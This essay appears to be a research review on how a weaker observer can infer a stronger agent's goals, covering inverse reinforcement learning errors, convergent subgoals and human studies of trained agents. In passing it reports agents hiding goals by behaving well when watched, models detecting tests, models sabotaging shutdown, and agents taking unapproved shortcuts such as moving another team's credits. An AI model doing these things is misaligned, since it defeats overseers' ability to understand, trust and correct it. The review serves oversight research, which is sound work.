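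The drawback is that the observer learns nothing from single moves. Partial deference is a compromise. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that its own estimate of 10% is right or that the engine has seen something that makes the figure 95%. The observer then judges the sacrifice only 1.4 times likelier from an engine that wants to lose than from one that wants to win.

| How the observer values the sacrifice | Belief that the engine wants to win, after one sacrifice | After two |
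|---|---|---|
| 10%, its own estimate | 83% | 20% |
| Either 10% or 95%, equally likely | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Defers completely to the engine | 99% | 99% |
| 95%, the true figure | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Partial deference makes the error much smaller, but the belief still moves the wrong way.

An observer can defer to the engine less in some positions than in others. If the engine can give checkmate at once, even a beginner can value that move correctly. Suppose the observer knows that one move wins immediately and thinks the alternative would leave a 70% chance of winning. With β = 5, seeing the engine take the win raises the observer's belief that it is trying to win from 50% to 82%. Moves like this are informative because the observer can judge them as well as the engine can. They are also rare, and an agent that wanted to hide its goal could behave well in exactly those positions.

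Otherwise the observer has to rely on results. Suppose it expects an engine this strong to get the result it wants in 95% of games. A win is then 19 times as likely if the engine wants to win than if it wants to lose. An observer that deferred throughout and started at 50% would be at 95% after one win. The observer that had lowered its estimate to 20% would be at 82% after one win and 99% after two. But each game gives only one result, after dozens of moves, when it is too late to affect that game.

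An observer also needs a reason to defer to the engine. Its record of wins can provide one, but winning is a sign of skill only if the engine was trying to win. A strong engine that wanted to lose would have lost those games, so a long run of wins is evidence of both the engine's strength and its goal, unless it wants to lose and always fails. That exception is the double reversal again, and knowing how the engine works rules it out.

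### How small a mistake can matter

The observer in this example was badly wrong about the sacrifice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a small mistake can do. The observer in the paper knows exactly how the agent behaves in every situation but has a slightly wrong model of how the agent chooses, and finds a reward function that explains the behavior.

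The resulting error ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred reward function ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true one, and 1 means it ranks them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer who guessed would get an error of roughly 0.5.

One of their results is that if the observer is wrong by any amount about how much less the agent cares about later rewards, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. Suppose each step of delay makes a reward worth 0.89 times as much to the walker, but the observer thinks the figure is 0.9. The walker can go straight to the library or pass through a square on the way. Take any reward function that explains the walker's route, and make a second version that adds 900 points for entering the square and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.9, the later loss counts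 as 900 on entering the square, so the two changes cancel out and the observer can't tell the versions apart. At the walker's actual 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, so the second version makes the square 10 points more attractive, which could outweigh everything else.

Another result, which applies just as widely, concerns where actions lead. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives 2 points for either diagonal but takes away 1 point for going straight. Both give an average of 1 point per attempt, so an observer who believes that the grid is slippery can't distinguish them. If the grid isn't slippery, every attempt goes straight, so the first function gives 1 point per attempt and the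 second takes 1 away. The observer of the queen sacrifice made a similar mistake, because it knew the rules of chess but was wrong about where the move would lead.

Even an observer with the right model can be misled by slightly inaccurate data. An agent that slightly prefers one option behaves almost the same as an agent that slightly prefers the other, so a small error in recording how often the agent takes each option can reverse the inferred preference. This problem affects every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including Boltzmann rationality.

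A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm in this setting, as Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer's β is too high, the inferred rewards are too small, and if it is too low, they are too large, but they stay in the right order. In the queen sacrifice too, β affected how fast the observer's belief changed but not in which direction.

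These results concern the worst case. A single pair of reward functions that the observer might confuse can break the guarantee, even if most pairs cause no trouble. The version with 900 points for entering a square is mathematically valid, but few people would consider it a plausible goal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer could do better by ruling out such functions in advance, as long as it doesn't rule out the true one. Their theorems also assume a finite number of situations and actions. The theorems show that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee accurate results when the model is slightly wrong, but they don't show how often the results are bad in practice.

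### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose goal the observer gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model only at the precise actions the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be likely in practice.

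Hong and colleagues' main result is that, under two conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward function is at most a constant times the error in the observer's model. Halving the model's error therefore halves this limit. The first condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The second, called log-concavity, roughly means that preferences change steadily as the reward changes. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems don't meet the second condition.

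They tested the idea on small grids and on a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. In one experiment, ten people flew the spacecraft and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights, then gave the observer a series of models of the pilot, ranging from a nearly perfect one to an exact copy of the program. As the model became more human-like, the observer's estimate of where the pilot was trying to land steadily improved.

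Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward function, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. They also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank an agent's options in opposite orders. The two papers don't contradict each other, because requiring a single best fit excludes the interchangeable reward functions on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend. In the experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. Inference is probably more robust when the observer already knows the kind of goal and has to infer only one detail.

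Hong and colleagues' limit is less reassuring for a weaker observer. It applies whichever side is stronger, but it is useful only if the observer's model is fairly accurate. Amateurs and Stockfish choose different moves in most positions, so an amateur who models the engine on their own judgement starts with a large error. Hong and colleagues could improve the observer's model by adding data about how people fly, but to improve a model of Stockfish, an amateur would need to know how good the engine's moves really are.

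### Wrong lists of options

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

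Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by whether the observer's list leaves out options the agent had, includes options it didn't have, or both. They also classify them by whether the best option on either list was available to the agent. They exclude cases in which the agent does something that isn't on the observer's list, because the observer would then know that the list was wrong.

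The simulations covered 24 cases of each type in small grid worlds, where a person crosses a field of lava to reach a goal and a robot infers how much the person minds lava and long journeys. The measure of harm, called regret, is how much worse the robot does by acting on its inference than it would have done with the right list. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Class | Mistake in the observer's list | Was the best option available to the agent? | Usual effect on the observer's confidence | Average regret |
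|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | Both | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class because most mistakes did not change what the robot did. Swapping the two lists turns A1 into A2 and vice versa, so any harm in one becomes an equal benefit in the other. B3's average is high because of a few disastrous cases, the worst with a regret of almost 25.

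These disasters happen when the agent's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks the agent had. In one case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list of possible routes included that one and several shorter, safer ones, but not the one the person had rejected. The robot concluded that the person preferred long routes with lava.

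The same thing can happen when the agent knows more than the observer. An ambulance driver knows that the bridge is closed and the ring road is flooded, so the driver takes a slow back road rather than an even slower farm track. The observer doesn't know about the closure, the flood or the track, and so thinks the driver has chosen the slowest of three routes and must want to be late.

### Is it safer to assume too few options?

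Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes the helpful class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They study robot arms that learn from people with disabilities or little experience of the controls. If someone wants the robot to carry coffee upright but can't steer well enough, they may spill most of it even when doing their best. If the robot assumes they could have made any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

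The argument assumes a person who always picks the best of their real options. If the robot's list of those options is too short, the person's choice is still the best one on it for their true goal, so the robot never rejects that goal. In the worst case, the list contains only the person's choice, which fits every goal equally well, and the robot learns nothing. If the list is too long, it may include an option the person didn't have that would have served their true goal better. The robot then rejects the true goal and can become certain of a wrong one.

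Jonnavittula and Losey built a robot that compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as a shakier version of the same path. Ten students used a joystick to teach it three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing properly. It inferred the students' goals more accurately than a robot that assumed they could have made any movement.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a list that is too short can only make the observer too cautious, while Freedman and colleagues found that it usually made the observer overconfident. The difference may come from how each paper's observer reasons. Each addition to the list can only rule goals out if the agent is sure to pick the best option, but when the observer allows for noise in the agent's choices, an addition can also weaken the leading explanation and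 leave the observer less sure.

Both papers have a robot watching a person with limited abilities, and short lists may not be safer for an observer watching a stronger agent. One of Jonnavittula and Losey's assumptions fits a stronger agent well, since it picks its best option more reliably than a person with a joystick does. But their proof also assumes that the observer knows how well each option serves each goal. In the queen sacrifice, the observer's list of moves was complete and correct, but the observer was wrong about the value of one move. Shortening the list would not have helped, because that move had to stay on it.

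Comparing the agent's choice only with simpler ones also assumes that the agent could not have done better. That is fair to someone who struggles with the controls. But suppose a highly skilled arm could keep the coffee level and tilts the cup to save time. An observer that compares this movement only with clumsier ones sees less coffee spilled than in any alternative. It may therefore mistake the tilt for a limitation and conclude that the arm is trying hard to keep the cup upright.

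The observer also cannot rely on waiting for the agent to reveal its other options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person with β = 5 has one good option and one bad one, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing them choose the bad one at least once in 50 demonstrations. A stronger agent would choose it even less often.

### Agents that plan badly

Researchers have built more realistic models of how agents choose, but these "boundedly rational" models mostly describe agents that plan imperfectly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. Their observer considers many combinations of goal and partial plan, keeps those that match what the agent does, and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end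 of it. The observer therefore doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance, which is impractical for all but the simplest tasks.

A model like this can recognise a goal from a failed attempt. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people animations of an agent trying to collect a gem from behind locked doors in a maze. In one, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors without fetching the other keys it needed, and got stuck. People inferred which gem it wanted as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach that gem. The limited planner inferred the same gem, while a Boltzmann model shifted towards a different one that the agent could still reach. Across 16 animations, the limited planner's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87.

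Agents can also change while the observer is watching. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated an agent that was still learning to navigate a small grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 attempts, an observer that treated the agent as fully trained assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Observers that allowed for learning usually did much better, even if they had some details of the learning process wrong.

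In all these studies, the observer can work out what the agent should have done and see where it fell short. Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the observer and the agent understand the maze in the same way. If the agent is stronger, the observer has to predict the choices of a planner that searches further than the observer can. The agent's planning limit is easy to raise in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, but the observer then has to do the extra planning for each goal it considers. A club player can't do that for Stockfish. The player could ask another strong engine to evaluate the queen sacrifice, but would then have to decide whether to trust that engine.

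## Intermediate aims that many final goals share

An observer who understands everything an agent does can still miss its final goal. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives the example of a farmer. Anyone can see that the farmer is growing crops and work out why he ploughs and weeds, but he would do much the same whether he meant to eat the crops or sell them.

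Unlike the observer of the queen sacrifice, who misjudged a move, the farmer's observer may judge every action correctly and still learn almost nothing about what the crops are for, because each action is about equally useful for both goals.

### How shared aims could hide a final goal

A convergent intermediate aim helps towards many different final goals. The usual examples are getting resources, gaining knowledge and keeping options open. In chess, keeping the king safe is useful both to a player who wants to win and to one who only wants a long game. Researchers have found the concept of king safety inside AlphaZero.

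Benson-Tilsen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals.
2. Agents with different final goals will therefore pursue the same aims, often with similar thoughts and actions.
3. So watching an agent pursue such an aim, or even reading its thoughts as it does so, needn't reveal what the aim is for.
4. These shared aims may make up most of the work towards an ambitious goal.
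5. An agent might therefore go most of the way towards an ambitious end while thinking and acting almost exactly as a harmless agent would.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Benson-Tilsen offers the last two as suspicions and doesn't claim to have proved them.

His reason for the fourth step is a statistical effect called the inspection paradox. Imagine ten final goals that each take six steps, three shared by all ten goals and three unique to that goal. Only three of the 33 different steps (9%) are shared, but they make up half of each agent's plan. An observer watching an agent will therefore see shared steps far more often than a list of all possible steps would suggest. How much more often depends on the goals, and nobody has measured it for ambitious ones.

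How well an agent pursues an intermediate goal may tell an observer little about its final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that an agent that wants resources for something else would be almost as good at getting them as one that wants them for their own sake. An AI that hoards materials and one that collects them to make paperclips both have to explore, build factories and lay railway tracks, and almost all the difficulty lies in that work. Remembering at the end that the materials are for paperclips takes very little extra thought.

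### What one diverging choice is worth

Steps that serve many goals can still reveal a little about which goal an agent has. Suppose an observer thinks two goals equally likely, and each action it sees is 1.05 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. If the actions are independent evidence, ten of them give odds of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6 to 1, for the first goal, so the observer's belief in it rises from 50% to only 62%.

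Now suppose the agent reaches a choice where the best action depends on which of the two goals it has, and it does something 20 times as likely under one goal as under the other. That single choice raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 95%, as much as 62 of the ordinary actions would.

When two goals lead to different choices, a weaker observer can also make larger errors and still infer the right goal. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 might mean that an action has a 42% chance under one goal and a 40% chance under the other. An observer who swaps those figures will count the action as evidence for the wrong goal, and hardly anyone can estimate a stronger agent's choices to within two percentage points. A ratio of 20 might mean 80% against 4%. An observer who misjudged both figures by ten points, as 70% and 14%, would still get a ratio of 5 in favor of the right goal.

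So an observer should spend less effort watching more of the same behaviour and more effort finding situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Benson-Tilsen's ambitious agent may not face such a situation until the end, when it already has the resources it needs. The observer would have to create one earlier.

### Can a weaker observer arrange one?

Researchers in goal recognition design try to change an agent's surroundings so that observers can recognize its goal sooner. They measure the problem by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while still following a good plan for more than one goal. In an example from *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), an agent can move up four times before anyone can tell where it is going. Removing one available action reduces the four steps to zero.

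Many such methods assume an agent that plans almost perfectly. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) instead trains a program to estimate worst-case distinctiveness from an environment and a model of the agent, which can be one that plans badly. It then searches for changes to the environment that reduce this estimate. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made the participants' goals easier to recognise.

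All this requires the observer to know what the agent would do under each goal, which is hard for a weaker observer. But the observer can choose how difficult the test is. For example, even a beginner can judge an immediate checkmate. These are rare in ordinary games, so the beginner can set up a position that has one and see whether Stockfish plays it.

The observer also has to think of the right candidate goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well as the chests. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An observer who was bad at the game could have designed this test, but would have had no reason to try it without suspecting that the agent valued keys.

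One useful test makes the intermediate aim unnecessary for a suspected final goal and checks whether the agent still pursues it. Suppose a neighbour promises to feed a farmer's household for a year. If the farmer was growing crops only to eat, he can now leave the field alone, but if he was growing them to sell, he will carry on. The test isn't perfect, because a farmer who no longer needs the food may decide to grow crops for money instead. Money often confounds tests of what people want in this way because it is useful for so many things.

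*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents tests of this kind for AI agents. It uses seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval. Each task has eight versions. In one, the rules allow the shortcut and it helps to finish the task, and in another it is still allowed but doesn't help. Comparing the two can show whether a model takes the shortcut because it is useful.

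Ten models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the models often broke the rules to finish the task, rather than because they consistently seek credits or access. But two of the ten models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

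Behaviour can also suggest an intermediate aim that the agent doesn't have. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks. The sabotage looks like self-preservation, but follow-up work found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of it.

### If the agent knows about the test

A test is much less informative if the agent recognises it. Suppose an agent has money left over after a job. A harmless agent always returns it, while one that wants money for some larger purpose returns it only 5% of the time. Seeing the agent return the money then favours the harmless goal by 20 to 1. But if the ambitious agent knows that someone is watching, and nine times in ten does what a harmless agent would do, it returns the money 90.5% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, so returning the money is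 almost no evidence that the agent is harmless.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about a particular test. Being trusted is useful for many final goals, so an agent that plans far enough ahead might return the money just to get a larger budget next time. The observer may not be able to tell that the agent is planning that far ahead.

Keeping the money would still be strong evidence against a harmless goal, since in this example a harmless agent never keeps it. Passing the test is only weak evidence of a harmless goal. Language models can reason about whether they are being tested and may behave differently if they think they are, so the observer can also try to make tests look like ordinary work, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. This is harder for a weaker observer, because the agent may notice clues that the observer didn't know it had left. Researchers have also trained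 models to hide an objective, to see whether investigators can find it.

### Do most goals really share these aims?

Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on many final goals leading to the same intermediate aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of such aims includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds support for only part of the list.

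Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer either one. Three biases appear when she has more options, or has to plan several decisions ahead:

- She tends to choose options that leave less to chance.
- She tends to keep her present desires.
- She tends to choose options that give her more choices later.

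A game with ten prizes illustrates the bias towards later choices. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the first one only about one time in ten.

A bias towards options that lead to further choices is different from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. In Gallow's model, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. The biases can also be slight. In one example, Sia chooses her three options 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

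One of the three aims, keeping one's current goals, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational, because once it has done so, it no longer has that goal to fail at.

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's account conflates: that something would be useful for many goals, and that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time or the risk of failure to most people.

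In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove that most agents will seek power. In the best-known attempt, Alexander Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room leads to several possible states, while shutdown leads to one state for ever. Of all the ways to arrange the same rewards among the states, more favour entering a room than shutting down. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

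Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, so counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, or designers could keep dangerous agents from doing harm by telling them about Dreamland. Among other objections, Thorstad argues that real designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

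Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. If one position lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits, since a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as a dead one. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the agent's goals matter. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. Tarsney expects convergence to be a better guide to agents with a real chance of near-total power.

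If convergence is weaker than Bostrom suggested, observers can learn more about an agent's final goal from its behaviour. If only some goals require a lot of money, then collecting a lot of it is evidence that an agent has one of those goals. The amount it collects and what it gives up to get it are also evidence. For example, a farmer who grows enough wheat to feed a town probably isn't growing it just for their own meals. Similarly, an agent that passes up a safe and easy chance to gain power probably doesn't have a goal that requires much of it.

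But these objections don't remove the observer's problem. Gallow and Thorstad ask what agents with random or unknown goals would do, while an observer usually has to choose between a few plausible goals. The farmer's two goals share nearly all their steps, even though an agent with random goals wouldn't take up farming. Similarly, how hard it is for a supervisor to infer an AI system's goal depends on how much its plausible goals overlap in the work it is doing.

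### The cost of mistaking a means for an end

An observer who only wants to predict what the farmer will do this spring can safely assume that he grows crops for their own sake. The mistake matters when someone acts on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant should cook her more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

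People choose some things for what they lead to, but a common way of learning a reward function from their choices assumes that they choose whatever is most rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where those steps lead, a program that makes this assumption will learn how promising each state is rather than how good it is in itself, even with unlimited data.

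They use a three-state world to show how much harm this can do. The agent starts in a waiting state worth 0. It can move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and then to the real goal, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the waiting state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that always heads for the goal needs 102 steps per round on average and gains 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

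Now suppose the program has wrongly learned that the stepping stone gives 1 point a step instead of taking 1 away. With this error, it calculates that heading for the goal earns 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 point every step. So it stays there permanently and loses 1 point a step under the true reward function, which is the worst possible average in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

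The proof covers only this small world, but something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers trained an agent to play it using a reward function learned from people's feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned function gave the agent points for climbing. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have stopped receiving points.

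An observer who saw only the climb would have had no reason to suspect a problem, since an agent that wanted the key would also have climbed the ladder. The goals led to different actions only at the top. In Alice's case, the assistant could create a situation where the goals lead to different choices by offering her ice cream that she knows is as healthy as the vegetables.

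## What people conclude from watching trained agents

Researchers can test how well people infer goals by training agents with reward functions they chose and asking volunteers what the agents are trying to do. Most of the agents in these experiments are simple programs that move around small grids or play old video games, and few are clearly better at the task than the volunteers. The experiments therefore show how well people infer goals when they can follow the agent's actions. The goals of an agent that people couldn't follow would probably be harder to infer, but these experiments can't show how much harder.

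### Seeing a wish to be safe

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer from watching a program learn. They first interviewed nine people, five of whom knew something about reinforcement learning. The participants watched videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 or 64 squares with holes in the ice and an exit. They imagined that they were teaching the program, but could not intervene, and said aloud what they thought was going on.

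The researchers collected 264 statements and found four common themes:

- **Goals:** what the agent was trying to do, such as avoid the holes or find a quick route.
- **Knowledge:** what it had found out, such as which row of squares was dangerous.
- **Decision making:** how it chose its moves, for example at random or by following a system.
- **Learning mechanisms:** how its experience changed it, for example by linking actions to places.

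The observers attributed some goals to the agent that were not in its reward function. One was to reach the exit "as safely as possible". They had mistaken an intermediate aim, avoiding the holes, for a final goal. This mistake is easy to make because the agent had to avoid the holes to reach the exit, so it would have behaved in much the same way if its only goal were to reach the exit.

The interviewers had also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it like a person. The second study used more neutral questions and replaced the human-like figure on the ice with two robots. One had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave a room without breaking any vases. The other was an arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table to a target. Thirty-four people watched each robot at early, middle and late stages of training. After every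 video, they answered a question about each theme, giving 816 answers in total.

The observers judged the robots' progress fairly well. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the arm improved faster later. By the last videos, they had almost stopped commenting that a robot lacked knowledge or was exploring its surroundings.

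The researchers had told participants what each robot was supposed to do and what earned it rewards, so this study can't show how well people infer goals. Some participants still attributed additional goals to the robots. One wrote that the arm wanted to place the box safely for the patient. The patient appeared only in the task description, and the arm's reward depended only on how close the box was to the target and whether it got there.

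Neither study involved an agent stronger than its observers. Anyone can find a way across a 64-square grid by looking at it, and in the early videos the robots were much worse at their tasks than the observers would have been. People can evidently credit an agent with motives it doesn't have even when its task is simple and they know its reward.

### Working out how much a robot minds mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) measured people's inferences more precisely. Its 216 participants were told which features affected a robot's reward, but not how much each one mattered. They had to work that out from demonstrations and then predict the robot's route in new places.

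In one of the three games, a delivery robot lost points for every move and for going through mud, and gained points for recharging its battery. Participants saw abstract shapes, so they couldn't guess that mud was bad. If the robot makes two extra moves to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two moves. If it then drives through mud when avoiding it would take four extra moves, the penalty for mud is at most as large as the penalty for four moves (it was actually equal to three).

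Participants watched five or seven demonstrations in each game and then predicted the best route in six new layouts. They got 86% of the easy ones right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. A layout counted as hard if few of the reward functions a participant might still believe in would produce the right route. Participants were also less confident about harder layouts, so they had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong.

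The researchers tested whether better demonstrations would help. Their method estimated what a viewer probably believed and chose the demonstration that should surprise them most. It raised accuracy on hard layouts from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, and had no significant effect overall. Participants also found these demonstrations more tiring. The method worked best when the demonstrations introduced the features gradually, but the overall score of 68% was not significantly better than the 66% to 67% that people achieved with the older method.

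The robot always took the best route for its reward function and the participants often failed to find it, so in that limited sense it was the stronger planner. But the grids were small enough to check a route by counting moves. Participants also had advantages that observers of a stronger agent usually lack: they had a complete list of what the robot might care about, the robot never made a mistake, and the researchers chose the demonstrations to be informative. The study doesn't show why people failed on the hard layouts, because someone who had inferred the reward function correctly could still have miscalculated the route.

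### Agents with similar priorities

People find it especially hard to tell which of two things an agent prefers when the preference is slight. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained several agents to drive on a motorway. One earned up to 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. Participants had to say whether this agent preferred speeding up or changing lanes, or was indifferent.

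People who saw only videos of the agent were right 18% or 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the clips. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right about a third of the time. Lane changes may have looked like the main goal because a fast car often has to change lanes to overtake.

Other participants saw still images with bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected from each action. They were right 44% or 55% of the time. In a second experiment, with agents playing Pacman, the bars also helped overall but made little difference to the hardest comparison. People who saw the bars were right more often than people who saw only videos, but were hardly more confident.

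Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, showed people how the picture of a game would have to change for an agent to act differently. If Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, it may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the path. If it takes that path in an altered picture without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost. Such pictures can help an observer tell a difference in goals from a lack of skill.

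The researchers trained three Pacman agents with different main goals: eating ghosts after they turned blue, eating power pills, and staying alive. When participants saw five scenes and the agent's action in each, they identified the main goal of 0.8 of the three agents on average. When participants also saw pictures altered to change the agent's action, the average was 1.65. The pictures helped even though about half of them failed to change the action.

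Participants with the pictures understood the agents better than those without, but were no better at picking which agent would score more points. Huber and colleagues suggest that many people expect an agent that survives longer to score more, although a reckless one can earn more by eating blue ghosts. People also need to understand the game to use what they have learned about an agent's goal.

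People who only watch an agent can also miss flaws that information about its inner workings would reveal. In the tank game described earlier, Anderson and colleagues report that only eight of the 124 participants noticed an error in the program's estimates, and all eight had seen the display of expected points. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a program that played the bat-and-ball game Breakout by relying on hint dots the researchers had added to the screen. After watching it play, 68% of participants thought it was mainly following the ball. When they saw maps of what affected its choices, 68% correctly identified the dots.

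The agents in these studies may have played better than some participants, but the researchers didn't set out to test that. Their results show that watching an agent can be a poor way to learn its priorities, even when the game is familiar and people choose from a short list of possible answers.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In these experiments, the researchers used what they had rewarded as a guide to the right answer. But an agent can learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. The best-known example comes from *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles,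 but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent's behaviour in the coin game is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Nobody could have detected this by watching the agent on the training levels, because getting the coin and reaching the end required the same actions. Observers needed a level where the two goals led to different choices. The game is easy for a person to follow, so the problem was not that the observers were weaker than the agent.

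After the researchers moved the coin, it was still unclear whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was trying to move right.

Another part of the same program estimated how much reward to expect in each situation, and the researchers used its estimates to train the part that chose the moves. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. An observer who looked only at the estimates would have reached a different conclusion, that the agent wanted to reach the wall. The reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study were more trustworthy, because those agents chose whichever action had the highest total estimate.

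An agent's results can also mislead observers about its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and found that it picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels. A simple program that always headed right got the coin in 55.5%, so the 59% is weak evidence that the agent wanted coins. The agent's small advantage probably came from being better at avoiding obstacles. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. To infer a goal from results, an observer needs to know how often an agent without that goal would get the same results.

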